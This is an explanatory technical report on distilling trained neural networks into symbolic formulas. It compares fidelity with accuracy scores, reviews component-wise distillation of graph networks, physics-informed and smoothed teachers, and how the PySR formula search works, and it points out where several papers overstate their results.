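# Distilling a trained neural network into a symbolic formula: measuring fidelity to the network and knowing what it proves

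## The teacher, the formula and the data they are compared with

Symbolic distillation approximates a trained neural network with a short mathematical formula. A researcher trains the network on data, records its outputs for many inputs, and then has a computer search for an expression, such as 3x₁ + sin(x₂), that reproduces those outputs. This report calls the network the *teacher* (T) and the expression the *formula* (S, because papers on distillation call it the student). People do this to get a model that takes less computation to run or is easier to read, and sometimes in the hope of finding an equation that holds in nature.

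A trained network is a function: numbers go in, numbers come out, and the same input always gives the same output. With two hidden layers and a single output it looks like this:

T(x) = W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Here x is the list of inputs, the W's are tables of weights, the b's are offsets, and σ is a simple operation applied to each number, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the measured targets, and the weights are then fixed. *Teaching the Teacher* (Dhar, Fong and Motani, 2025) uses networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each. With eight inputs, such a network has 11,101 adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell how the output depends on the inputs by reading them. Part of a network can also serve as the teacher, because it too is a function that turns some numbers into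 others.

Symbolic regression produces the formula by searching for both its form and its constants. Ordinary regression only fits the constants in a form somebody has chosen, such as a and b in the straight line a + bx. In symbolic regression, the user supplies building blocks (arithmetic, perhaps sines, exponentials and logarithms), and the program combines them into candidate expressions, keeps those that fit well and varies them. Since a longer expression can nearly always fit better, the program also tracks complexity, usually as the number of nodes when the expression is drawn as a tree. For example, 2x + 1 has five nodes: the plus, the times, the 2, the x and the 1. The result is typically a Pareto front, the short list of candidates that no other candidate beats on both error and complexity.

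Distillation runs this search on the teacher's outputs instead of the measurements. Dhar and colleagues describe the usual procedure in two stages. Given N inputs xᵢ with measured targets yᵢ, the first stage picks the weights of the teacher T to minimise the mean of (yᵢ − T(xᵢ))². The second stage replaces each yᵢ with T(xᵢ) and looks for the expression S that minimises the sum of (T(xᵢ) − S(xᵢ))². Any information S contains about the world therefore comes through T, unless somebody later *refits* the formula by adjusting its constants, but not its form, on the original data.

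### How the method developed

The idea began with decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions that end in a classification. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a tree to classify cases the way a given network does. The network served as an oracle, labeling new inputs that the algorithm generated when it needed more examples to choose a question. Their heart-disease data covered 303 patients, but TREPAN used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question.

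Formula search developed separately. Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, trace it from early rule-based systems such as BACON to the genetic programming that John Koza popularised in the 1990s. Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, applied such a search to motion-tracking recordings of oscillators and pendulums, with no network involved, and found, among other things, the energy law of a double pendulum. They wrote that the algorithm had no prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012) disputed this in their *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*. They showed algebraically that the published scoring rule gives every candidate the same score when a system has more than two variables, and that the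 similar rule that would work has Hamilton's equations or Newton's second law built into it. *Science* had rejected an earlier version of their objection, but the algebra is one line long and easy to check.

*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) combined the two lines of work by fitting formulas to the internal parts of graph networks, which model objects and the interactions between them. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) introduced a general-purpose package that records the inputs and outputs of any component of a PyTorch network, fits formulas to them, and can replace the component with a formula.

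### One score, three comparisons

Craven and Shavlik measured accuracy and fidelity separately. *Accuracy* was the percentage of test cases that the tree classified correctly, and *fidelity* was the percentage on which it agreed with the network. On the heart-disease data, the network was 84.5% accurate, and the tree was 81.8% accurate with 94.1% fidelity. Of the four datasets, heart disease gave the second-highest fidelity and the lowest accuracy.

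When outputs are numbers and not classes, the usual score is R², which is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the target. A perfect match scores 1. Predicting the target's mean every time scores 0, and a model that does worse than that scores below zero. The definition needs a target and a set of predictions, and distillation offers three pairings:

- Formula against teacher (fidelity): R²(T, S) = 1 − Σ(T(xᵢ) − S(xᵢ))² / Σ(T(xᵢ) − T̄)²
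- Teacher against data (the teacher's accuracy): R²(y, T) = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − T(xᵢ))² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²
- Formula against data (the formula's accuracy): R²(y, S) = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − S(xᵢ))² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

T̄ is the mean of the teacher's outputs and ȳ is the mean of the data. The denominator is the spread of the teacher's outputs for fidelity and the spread of the data for accuracy, so an error of a given size can lower one score more than the other.

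Five made-up points are enough to pull the scores apart. The formula is S(x) = 2x.

| x | Data y | Teacher T(x) | Formula S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The formula differs from the teacher by 1 at each end, for a total squared error of 2. The teacher's outputs have a total squared spread of 26 around their mean of 4, so fidelity is 1 − 2/26 = 0.92. The teacher also differs from the data by 1 at each end, and the data have a total squared spread of 16, so the teacher's accuracy is 1 − 2/16 = 0.88. The formula differs from the data by 2 at each end, because its error relative to the teacher and the teacher's error relative to the data have the same sign and add up. Its total squared error is 8, so its accuracy is 1 − 8/16 = 0.50.

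Now suppose the measurements had been 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and training had still produced the same teacher. Fidelity is still 0.92 because its calculation does not use y, but the formula's accuracy is now a perfect 1.

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports a result on real data similar to the first case. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula's fidelity was 0.92, but it scored only 0.67 against the actual costs, while the network scored 0.87. A linear model fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78. Such a *direct baseline* shows whether fitting to the network's predictions instead of the data improved the result, and here it lowered the score by 0.11. Craven and Shavlik found the opposite on the heart data, where their tree extracted from a network reached 81.8%, while C4.5, a conventional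 tree-building algorithm, reached only 71.0% without the network's help.

The candidate with higher fidelity can also fit the data less well. *When stakes are high* (Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté, 2020) compared simple models of insurance claims with a complex one, which was a large collection of small decision trees, not a network. On one of the six portfolios, a linear model fitted to the complex model's predictions had a fidelity of 0.89. A second model, fitted to the original claims using groupings of the inputs that the complex model suggested, had a fidelity of 0.86. But the second model's error on the claims was only 0.10% above the complex model's, compared with 0.22% for the linear model. These differences are small, and on the other five portfolios the second model had both higher fidelity and lower error. Still, a model that was not fitted to the teacher's outputs can have a fidelity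 score, and often a good one.

Papers do not always make clear which comparison they report. *Teaching the Teacher* describes the formulas from the standard procedure as having "poor predictive accuracy" in its abstract and calls them "low-fidelity symbolic models" in its introduction. Both could be true of the same formula, but an R² compares the formula with either the data or the network's outputs, and readers have to find out which.

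The measurements also differ from the *truth*, f, which is the relationship that generated them, because they usually contain noise. Researchers seldom know f unless they have simulated the data. In one of Eshbaugh's tests the truth was f(x) = x sin(x) for x between −4 and 4, with random noise of standard deviation 0.2 added. If the inputs are spread evenly over that range, even the exact function scores only about 0.97 against the noisy values. The network's score of 0.98 was therefore about as high as any model could reach, allowing for chance variation in the sample. A straight line fitted to that network had a fidelity of −0.01, about what can be expected when a line is fitted to a curve with two humps. With real measurements the highest achievable score is unknown, so a score of 0.80 may mean a poor model or a good model of a noisy quantity.

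All these scores are also averages over particular inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this "empirical fidelity" on a finite set of points from exact equivalence, where the simple model equals the complex one at every input in the domain. Some methods for decision trees guarantee equivalence, but symbolic regression normally provides only empirical fidelity.

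### Three claims about a formula

Someone who distills a network into a formula may want to claim that the formula is a substitute for the network that takes less compute, that it describes how the network computes, or that it is a law of the world. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is mostly not evidence for the others.

A formula that stands in for the teacher need not match the truth, but it must stay close to the teacher on the inputs the job involves, in the quantity the job depends on, and it must save something. The choice of quantity can change which formula does best. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes using a formula in place of a network that predicts how fast a system is changing, in order to search for conditions under which the system misbehaves. The candidate of complexity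 30 matched the rates of change best, but a candidate of complexity 23 did better when the researchers simulated whole trajectories. The saving needs measuring as well. When Tan and colleagues replaced one layer's worth of computation in a small language model with formulas, the model ran 2.4% faster and predicted text slightly worse.

The claim that a formula describes how the network computes is about the steps between input and output, so outputs alone cannot settle it. For example, a network with two ReLU units that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and the formula √(x²) both give the absolute value of x. Fidelity is exactly 1 on every input, yet the network never squares anything or takes a root. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness and agreement on the internal steps explanatory faithfulness.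 The formula max(x, −x) would match the network's outputs just as well as √(x²) does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a problem of identifiability. If tests on a network cannot distinguish two explanations, it argues, the result should be the whole set of explanations that fit, and picking one is arbitrary. Evidence about how the network computes has to come from its intermediate values and from what happens when somebody changes them.

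Two models can produce the same outputs but rely on different inputs, and a test for this doesn't need access to their internals. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which is about using one language model to explain another, removes parts of the input one at a time and checks whether both models' outputs change in similar ways. A formula that passes this test is a better description of the network's behaviour, but the test doesn't show whether the formula follows the network's internal steps.

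A claim that a formula describes the world needs evidence from the world. In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about a phenomenon. An auditor may have good reason to care how the model behaves on combinations of inputs that never occur, but that behaviour is useful to a scientist only if it corresponds to something real. They ask scientists to estimate how far the model itself may be off, as well as the error in describing it. In their example, a network predicts pupils' mathematics grades partly from their grades in Portuguese. The estimated relationship is well determined for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20, but could be far off outside that range, where there are few pupils. A formula that copied the network perfectly would have the same weakness, and its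 fidelity score would not show it.

A formula needs more than a close fit to the measurements to count as a law. Bartlett and colleagues report that participants at a Royal Society meeting in April 2025 judged mean squared error insufficient for assessing a formula, since one that interpolates well may extrapolate badly or make no physical sense. The participants wanted further evidence, including simplicity, robustness under uncertainty, and a way to identify the regimes in which a formula can be trusted.

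## Choosing what to distil and preparing the teacher

A formula can copy a whole network or one component of it. Copying the whole network is simpler and usually makes sense when there are only a handful of inputs. But Tan and colleagues point out that the computation needed for a formula search grows exponentially with the number of inputs. It grows only in proportion to the number of outputs, because each output gets its own formula. A network with hundreds of inputs is therefore impractical to copy whole, though its parts may be manageable. Researchers can also build and train a network so that it is easier to copy.

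### Splitting the network

Cranmer and colleagues explain the advantage of splitting with an invented problem. Every example in the data consists of 100 items and one target value z, and five numbers (a, b, c, d, e) describe each item. The true rule applies a function g to each item, adds up the results, and applies another function f to the total:

z = f(g(item 1) + g(item 2) + … + g(item 100)), where g = exp(c) + cos(2a) and f(s) = s²

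A program that searches for the entire rule at once has to pair every candidate for f with every candidate for g. If there are 10⁹ candidates for each, that makes 10¹⁸ pairs. Searching for f and g separately would involve only 2 × 10⁹ candidates. At a million candidates per second, the joint search would take about 32,000 years and the separate searches 33 minutes. Real programs don't try every candidate, so these times only illustrate how much smaller the problem becomes.

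Searching for f and g separately requires values of g, which nobody has measured for any item. A teacher network with the same layout can estimate them. The researcher puts one small network in place of g and another in place of f, with the sum between them, and trains both together to predict z. The researcher can then record each small network's inputs and outputs and fit a formula to them.

The researcher has to choose this layout before training, and the method depends on the choice being roughly right. Training also determines only what the two networks compute together, not what each computes separately. If the rule were z = f(g(x)), with no sum, the first network could output g(x)³ and the second could take the cube root before applying f, without changing any prediction. A formula fitted to the first network would then describe g(x)³, and in a less tidy case it might describe something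 unrecognisable. A sum between the two networks removes most of this freedom.

A single component can still have too many inputs to distil directly. In the first version of their paper, Tan and colleagues replaced blocks in three layers of a small language model with formulas. Each block has 1,536 inputs and 1,536 outputs, so they first compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8 using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The original model scored 10.62. Compression alone added 3.11, and compression plus the formulas added 3.14, so nearly all the damage came from compression.

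### Forces inside a graph network

The experiment that established component-wise distillation used simulated particles. Cranmer and colleagues simulated groups of four or eight particles in two and three dimensions, under six kinds of force. These included springs, attraction that falls off as 1/r or 1/r² with distance r, and the forces between electric charges. They then trained graph networks to predict each particle's acceleration from the particles' masses, charges, positions and velocities. The network computes its prediction for particle i in three steps:

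1. For every other particle j, an *edge function* φᵉ takes the properties of both particles and outputs a list of numbers, called a *message*.
2. The network adds up all the messages sent to particle i, component by component.
3. A *node function* φᵛ takes the summed message and particle i's own properties, and outputs the predicted acceleration.

In symbols, with vᵢ for the properties of particle i:

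predicted acceleration of i = φᵛ(vᵢ, Σⱼ φᵉ(vᵢ, vⱼ))

The edge and node functions are ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 300 units each. The layout copies Newtonian mechanics, in which the forces from individual particles add up to a net force, and dividing the net force by the mass gives the acceleration. However, the training loss compares only accelerations, so the layout alone does not guarantee that a message will correspond to a force.

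Cranmer and colleagues give a short argument for why it should. Leave mass aside, and suppose the network predicts the net force perfectly for any number of neighbours. If a single neighbour sends message e₁, then φᵛ(e₁) = F₁, the force from that neighbour. If a different neighbour sends e₂, then φᵛ(e₂) = F₂. With both present, the summed message is e₁ + e₂ and the net force is F₁ + F₂, so

φᵛ(e₁ + e₂) = φᵛ(e₁) + φᵛ(e₂)

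A continuous function with this property is linear, so it is multiplication by some matrix M. If the message e has as many components as the force F and M has an inverse, then e = M⁻¹F, so each component of the message is a weighted sum of the components of the force.

Training does not fix the weights. In two dimensions, for example, the edge function might send the pair (2Fₓ + F_y, Fₓ − F_y). Adding the two numbers and dividing by 3 gives Fₓ, and subtracting twice the second from the first and dividing by 3 gives F_y. The same steps recover the total force after the messages are summed over many neighbours, so the predictions are as good as if the messages were the forces themselves. A nonlinear transformation of the forces can't be undone in this way after summing. If two neighbours pull with forces of 1 and 2 and the messages are the cubes, the total is 9, whose cube root is 2.08 and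 not 3.

A formula for one message component can therefore show how a force depends on distance, but its mix of directions and overall strength are arbitrary. If the number of particles is fixed, the messages can also include a constant that the node function later subtracts.

### Four ways to train it

The argument fails when the message has more components than the force. M then has no inverse, and many different messages lead to the same acceleration. Cranmer and colleagues compared four ways of training the network:

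- *Standard*: messages of 100 components, with no restriction.
- *Bottleneck*: messages of two or three components, the same as the number of dimensions in the simulation.
- *L1*: 100 components, plus a penalty on their absolute size that pushes unneeded ones towards zero.
- *KL*: 100 components, each a random draw with a mean and variance that the network sets, plus a penalty for departing from a standard normal distribution. An unneeded component becomes pure noise.

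They then picked the two or three most active message components and fitted each as a weighted sum of the true force components. An R² of 1 means the messages are forces up to a linear transformation.

| Force | Dimensions | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges | 2 | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges | 3 | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| 1/r | 2 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
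| 1/r | 3 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| 1/r² | 2 | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| 1/r² | 3 | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Springs | 2 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Springs | 3 | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 |

The bottleneck worked on all eight systems. The L1 penalty worked on six and failed on charged particles, where its messages correlated with the forces no better than those of the unrestricted network. Cranmer and colleagues write that L1 gave the highest correlations, but in their table it beats the bottleneck only on springs in three dimensions.

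A network's accuracy does not show whether its messages are forces. For charges in three dimensions, the L1 network had the lowest test error of the four, at 0.94 compared with 0.99 for the bottleneck, but its messages had an R² of only 0.002 with the forces. For springs in two dimensions, the standard and bottleneck networks had nearly equal errors, 0.047 and 0.046, but R² values of 0.032 and 1.000. The check in the table needs the true forces, which the researchers had because they wrote the simulation. They had no true pairwise quantities to compare with when they later applied the method to dark matter.

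### The force laws that came out

To get formulas, Cranmer and colleagues recorded the most active message component and ran Eureqa, a symbolic regression program that grew out of Schmidt and Lipson's work. They gave it the masses, charges and coordinates, along with some ready-made variables that make the search easier, such as the displacement Δx and the distance r. For springs in two dimensions with the L1 penalty, the result was

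1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

Collecting terms gives approximately (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). A spring with a natural length of 1 pulls with a force proportional to r − 1 in the direction (Δx/r, Δy/r), so its components are proportional to Δx(1 − 1/r) and Δy(1 − 1/r). The formula therefore has the correct dependence on distance, and 0.60 and 1.36 are the arbitrary weights. Before collecting, each weight appears twice with nearly the same value, which is a good sign because the search could have given the two copies different values.

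For the 1/r² force in three dimensions, the bottleneck network gave

(0.021Δx − 0.077Δy)m₂/r³

The power is 3 because the direction contributes an extra factor of 1/r. The missing Δz is harmless, since a weighted sum may give one component almost no weight. But the mass of the receiving particle, m₁, is also missing, even though the simulated force is proportional to m₁m₂.

Tan and colleagues found the same gap when they repeated the experiment with both the 1/r and the 1/r² force. They explain that the network makes the same predictions whether the edge function computes the force and the node function divides it by m₁, or the edge function computes the acceleration directly, in which case m₁ has already cancelled. In the argument above, the matrix M can depend on the receiving particle's properties because the node function has them as inputs. A reader who mistook the formula for the force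 law would conclude that the pull on a body does not depend on that body's mass.

The method also recovered a force that is zero within a distance of 2, including the switch at r = 2. It sometimes failed, most often when training had not produced compact messages. After fitting a formula to each part of the network, Cranmer and colleagues replaced each part with its formula and refitted the constants to the original data, because errors from the separate fits would otherwise accumulate.

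They also tried a network that predicts energy instead of force. It sums one number per pair of particles and one per particle to get the total energy, then calculates the motion from that total's derivatives using Hamilton's equations. Each pair contributes a single number, so there are no directions to mix. On the charged-particle system where the L1 penalty had failed, this version gave 0.0019q₁q₂/r, the correct form for electrical potential energy. It requires more prior knowledge of the physics, because the researcher has to know that the system has an energy of this kind.

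### Pruning the messages

Tan and colleagues added a fifth way to train the network, which is to prune its message components during training. *Pruning Demo*, a tutorial for their software package SymTorch, explains that large representations often mix several features, which makes a readable relationship hard to extract. The network starts with 100 message components. The program measures how much each one varies over 10,240 sample inputs and sets the least variable to zero, repeating this on a schedule that ends 65% of the way through training.

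According to the paper, pruning has an advantage over the bottleneck because it doesn't require knowing the system's dimension beforehand. But the paper also describes pruning until the number of components matches that dimension, so these tests relied on knowing it. Pruning might reveal the dimension of an unfamiliar system, perhaps at the point where removing more components starts to make the predictions worse, but this experiment does not test that.

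They fitted formulas to two message components for each of four forces in two dimensions, giving eight fits per training method. By their count, the bottleneck and pruned networks gave the correct form in all eight, the L1 network in six, and the standard and KL networks in four each. The standard network did better than the near-zero R² values from 2020 would suggest. For springs, though, both of its fitted components depended on Δy alone, so the other 98 components must have contained the rest of the force.

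Their standard for success is loose. One of the formulas they list as successful, for the 1/r² force with the L1 penalty, is m₂(Δx + Δy + 0.435)/r³. The true law has no 0.435 term. When Δx and Δy cancel, the corresponding mixture of force components is zero, but the formula gives 0.435m₂/r³. The formula resembles the law, but claiming that a method has recovered a law requires algebraic equivalence. They also gave the search Δx, Δy and r as inputs, and added 0.01 to r because the simulation did so. SymTorch's *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs*, the tutorial for this experiment, presents such variable transforms as one of the package's features. Providing these transforms is reasonable, but each gives the search part of the answer.

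### Teachers that already have the equation

A researcher can also build knowledge into the teacher through the training loss. A *physics-informed neural network* is an ordinary network whose loss includes a penalty for violating a known differential equation:

loss = error on the data + λ₁ × (violation of the equation)² + λ₂ × (violation of the initial conditions)² + λ₃ × (violation of the boundary conditions)²

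The researcher chooses the weights λ. Software can calculate the exact derivatives of a network's output, so it can check the equation at any point, including points without measurements.

Tan and colleagues trained such networks on ten points from each of three textbook systems: heat spreading along a rod, a vibrating string and a damped oscillator. They then sampled 5,000 points from each trained network and ran a formula search on those samples.

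| System | True solution | Distilled formula | Left for the data to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | sin(πx) · e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t) | The diffusion constant α |
| Wave | sin(πx) · cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) · cos(2.105t) | The wave speed c |
| Oscillator | 1.005 · e^(−2t) · cos(19.90t − 0.100) | e^(−2.000t) · cos(19.625t) | Amplitude and phase |

The formulas are close to the true solutions, but the loss had already determined most of their form. In the heat problem, the loss contained the equation ∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x², the condition that both ends of the rod stay at zero, and the starting temperature sin(πx). Substituting u = g(t)sin(πx) into the equation gives g′(t) = −απ²g(t). Since g(0) = 1, the solution is u = e^(−απ²t)sin(πx), and no other solution fits the conditions. The loss therefore determines the sine, the exponential, their product and the factor of π, leaving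 only the value of α to be determined from the ten data points.

One exact measurement would be enough to find α. At the middle of the rod at time 1, the temperature is 0.139, and −ln(0.139)/π² is 0.20, the true value of α. Training also fitted α as a parameter, giving 0.196. Somebody who knew the solution to the heat equation could have taken this fitted value and written down the formula without any symbolic regression. The wave problem is the same, with c in place of α.

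For the oscillator, the researchers wrote both physical constants into the loss through the equation x″ + 4x′ + 400x = 0. Every oscillating solution decays as e^(−2t) and has a frequency of √396, or about 19.90, so the data determined only the amplitude and phase. The distilled formula got the frequency slightly wrong, at 19.625, and left out the phase. These two errors partly cancel, since 19.625t and 19.90t − 0.100 are equal at about t = 0.36. They diverge later, when the oscillation has mostly died away and the difference adds little to the fitting error.

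SymTorch's tutorial for these examples, *Physics-Informed Neural Network (PINN)*, describes them as discovering the true solutions "including the value of unknown constants". In the paper's oscillator experiment, however, the decay rate and frequency were already known. The table is better read as evidence that symbolic regression can recover a known formula from a network that has learned it well. The approach might be more useful for an equation with no known closed-form solution, where a distilled formula would be a new approximation.

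For the heat problem, the first version of the paper compares networks trained with and without the equation in the loss. An ordinary network with the same architecture, trained on the same ten points, had a mean squared error of 0.0078 over the whole range of x and t, while the physics-informed network had 0.0000074. Since the true solution has a variance of 0.048, these errors correspond to R² values of 0.84 and 0.9998. The researchers distilled both networks, but only the physics-informed one gave the correct form. They do not print the formula that the ordinary network gave. The current version distils only the physics-informed networks, so its readers cannot see that the method failed without the equation.

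### Smoother teachers

Most datasets come with neither a known equation nor an obvious way to split the problem. For such cases, Dhar and colleagues propose making the teacher smoother. They argue that ordinary networks learn "spiky" functions, which a short formula cannot follow. Their main remedy adds a penalty on the slope of the network's output:

loss = mean squared error + λ × average of ‖J(x)‖²

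The *Jacobian* J(x) is the list of the output's slopes with respect to each input at the point x, and ‖J(x)‖² is the sum of their squares. The average is over the training inputs.

The penalty strongly affects small, rapid wiggles. Suppose a teacher has learned x + 0.1 sin(50x). The wiggle never moves the output by more than 0.1, and removing it would change the mean squared error by at most about 0.005. But the slope is 1 + 5cos(50x), whose average square is 13.5, and the wiggle accounts for 12.5 of that. Any λ above 0.0004 therefore makes the total loss lower without the wiggle than with it, even if the wiggle is really in the data. Once the network drops the wiggle, the formula search only has to find x.

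Their other remedy penalises the network's *Lipschitz constant*, which is the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it. This penalty limits the steepest slope anywhere, while the Jacobian penalty limits the average slope over the data.

Dhar and colleagues tested both penalties on 20 datasets, with 50 trials on each. Compared with formulas distilled from an ordinary teacher, the Jacobian penalty raised the formula's R² by 0.053 on average and the Lipschitz penalty raised it by 0.036. They report p < 10⁻⁶ for the improvement. But three datasets account for more than half of the Jacobian gain, so the average gain on the other 17 is at most about 0.03.

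These R² values almost certainly compare the formula with the data, not with the teacher. Dhar and colleagues never write out the calculation, but they call the score "predictive accuracy" and "test R²". In the first version of the paper, they also compare it with the R² of XGBoost, a standard prediction method trained without the teacher. That comparison makes sense only if both scores use the data as the target. So the gains are in accuracy. They fit the idea that a smoother teacher is easier to copy, but they do not measure how closely the formula follows the teacher.

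The first version reported a much more impressive average improvement, 120% over five datasets. Nearly all of it came from a dataset on the strength of concrete, where the formula's R² rose from 0.10 to 0.60, or by 515%. The other four improved by between 0% and 59%. For each dataset, the researchers had tried six values of λ, including zero, and kept the one whose formula scored best, so the method could never score worse than the ordinary one. R² on the concrete dataset also changed erratically with λ, from 0.60 at 0.001 to 0.10 at 0.01, 0.42 at 0.05 and 0.10 at 0.1. If smoothness had been responsible, the scores should have changed more gradually. Luck in the formula search is a likelier explanation, and the 50 trials per dataset in the current version make the 0.053 much more believable than the 120%.

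The penalty flattens real slopes as well as spurious ones. For a straight line, with an input whose variance is 1, the loss is lowest when the network learns the true slope divided by 1 + λ. With λ at 0.1, the slope is 9% too shallow, and the teacher's R² falls to 0.992 even on noise-free data. R² can fall much further on real data. On California Housing, a dataset of house prices, the teacher's R² was 0.771 without a penalty and 0.628 with a Jacobian weight of 0.1. Two of the inputs are latitude and longitude, and prices can change sharply over a short distance, so much of the variation that the penalty removed was probably real.

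A less accurate teacher can still lead to a more accurate formula if the original formula was much less accurate than its teacher. In the first version's experiments on the same housing data, the ordinary teacher scored 0.77 and its formula only 0.37. In the current version, Dhar and colleagues repeated the California Housing test with PySR, a stronger search program, and found that formulas from the smoothed teachers were also more accurate than formulas fitted directly to the data. This comparison matters more to someone deciding whether to train a teacher at all.

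In the first version, the Jacobian penalty also made training about ten times slower, and the best λ differed from one dataset to another. The penalty did not help when the student was a decision tree. On the concrete data, trees from the ordinary and smoothed teachers scored 0.709 and 0.706, probably because a tree approximates any function by steps and gains little from smoothness. If the true function contains a jump, like the force in Cranmer and colleagues' simulations that switches off within a distance of 2, a slope penalty will smooth it out in the teacher, and a formula that copies the teacher well will reproduce the smoothed version.

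## Searching for a formula and picking one from the candidates

After recording the teacher's inputs and outputs, a researcher uses a program to search for a formula. The program cannot try every expression, because a formula may contain any real number as a constant, so the result depends on how it searches. SymTorch and the later tests by Dhar and colleagues both use PySR, an open-source package. Cranmer (2023) explains how it works in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*.

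### How PySR searches

PySR stores each expression as a tree and keeps several separate populations of trees. PySR's *API Reference* gives the current defaults as 31 populations of 27 expressions each. The populations start with small random expressions such as 3.2 + x₁, and PySR then repeats these steps in each one:

1. *Tournament.* Draw 15 expressions at random and compare their errors. The best one wins 98.2% of the time. Otherwise the second best gets the same chance, and so on.
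2. *Mutation or crossover.* Copy the winner and change it at random, for example by swapping an operator, adding a node or replacing a branch with a constant. In about 3% of cases, take two winners and exchange branches between them.
3. *Replacement.* Put the new expression in the place of the oldest one in the population.
4. *Simplification and tuning.* After many rounds of the first three steps, rewrite expressions in simpler equivalent forms and adjust the constants in some of them to reduce the error.
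5. *Recording and migration.* Save the best expression found so far at each complexity in a "hall of fame". Copy some expressions from there, and from the other populations, into this one.

Suppose the teacher's outputs follow 3x + sin(x), and a crossover swaps the 1 in 2x + 1 for the sin(x) in x · sin(x). The results are 2x + sin(x) and x · 1. The first has the right form, and tuning only has to change the 2 to a 3.

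If the constants weren't tuned, the search could easily discard a formula with the correct form. For example, sin(2x) differs from sin(3x) by only one constant, but over a long range of x its R² against sin(3x) is −1, which is worse than a constant function would score. PySR therefore adjusts constants with BFGS, a standard method that uses the slope of the error to determine which way to move them.

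PySR takes other steps to keep the search from settling too early. It replaces the oldest expression rather than the worst, which stops one early success from filling the population with its descendants. It simplifies expressions only occasionally, because a useless expression can be one mutation away from a useful one. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but a single mutation turns it into x·x − x·y. In tournaments, PySR also multiplies each expression's error by a factor that grows with the number of recent candidates of the same complexity. This makes expressions of common complexities less likely to win, so the search keeps working on both short and long expressions.

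The result is the Pareto front. PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data*, the home page of its documentation, shows the front for 100 points with five inputs, generated from 2.5382cos(x₃) + x₀² − 0.5:

| Complexity | Formula | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.43 | 42.35 |
| 3 | x₀² | 3.44 |
| 5 | x₀² − 0.28 | 3.36 |
| 6 | x₀² + cos(x₃) | 1.37 |
| 8 | x₀² + 2.46cos(x₃) | 0.25 |
| 10 | x₀² + 2.538(cos(x₃) − 0.197) | 0.00 |

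The last formula is the generating rule rearranged, since 2.538 × 0.197 is 0.5. The search also left out the three inputs that have no effect.

### What the user fixes in advance

The search can only find formulas built from the operators it is given. With only addition and multiplication, every candidate is a polynomial, so the search can approximate a sine wave but not express it exactly. In other cases, leaving out an operator may only make a formula longer. Without division, 1/r can be written as exp(−1 · log(r)) for positive r, which takes five nodes instead of three. Still, PySR's *Tuning and Workflow Tips* recommends using as few operators as possible, because each one adds combinations to search. It also suggests banning nested forms such as sin(sin(x)), which turn up often.

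An operator can also produce formulas that fit the values well but have the wrong slopes. Behmer, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman-α Forest Emulator*, distilled a model that predicts how hydrogen gas between galaxies absorbs the light of quasars. Their teacher was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between simulations, rather than a neural network, but the procedure is the same. They wanted to use the formulas' slopes as well as their values. Formulas with sines and cosines had slopes that differed from the teacher's by more than a factor of ten, so they dropped both operators. They also replaced x/y with x/√(1 + y²) to avoid division by zero.

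The complexity limit rules out any formula above a certain size. The heat solution in the previous section, sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t), has nine nodes, so a search with a limit of eight would have missed it. The user can also make some operators count as more than one node. By default, SymTorch counts a sine or an exponential as 3, which raises the same formula's complexity to 13. Complexities from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers count the same way. PySR's workflow tips suggest setting the limit slightly above the desired size, for example at 35 for a formula of 30 nodes, to give the search room to explore.

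A formula can only use the input variables the search receives. Behmer and colleagues had 11 physical parameters, too many for one search, so they fitted a separate formula for each while holding the other ten at central values, then added up the effects. The sum was within 1% of the teacher on average for most of the combinations tested, but it cannot represent interactions between parameters. When they varied three related parameters of helium reionisation together, the error reached 9.79%.

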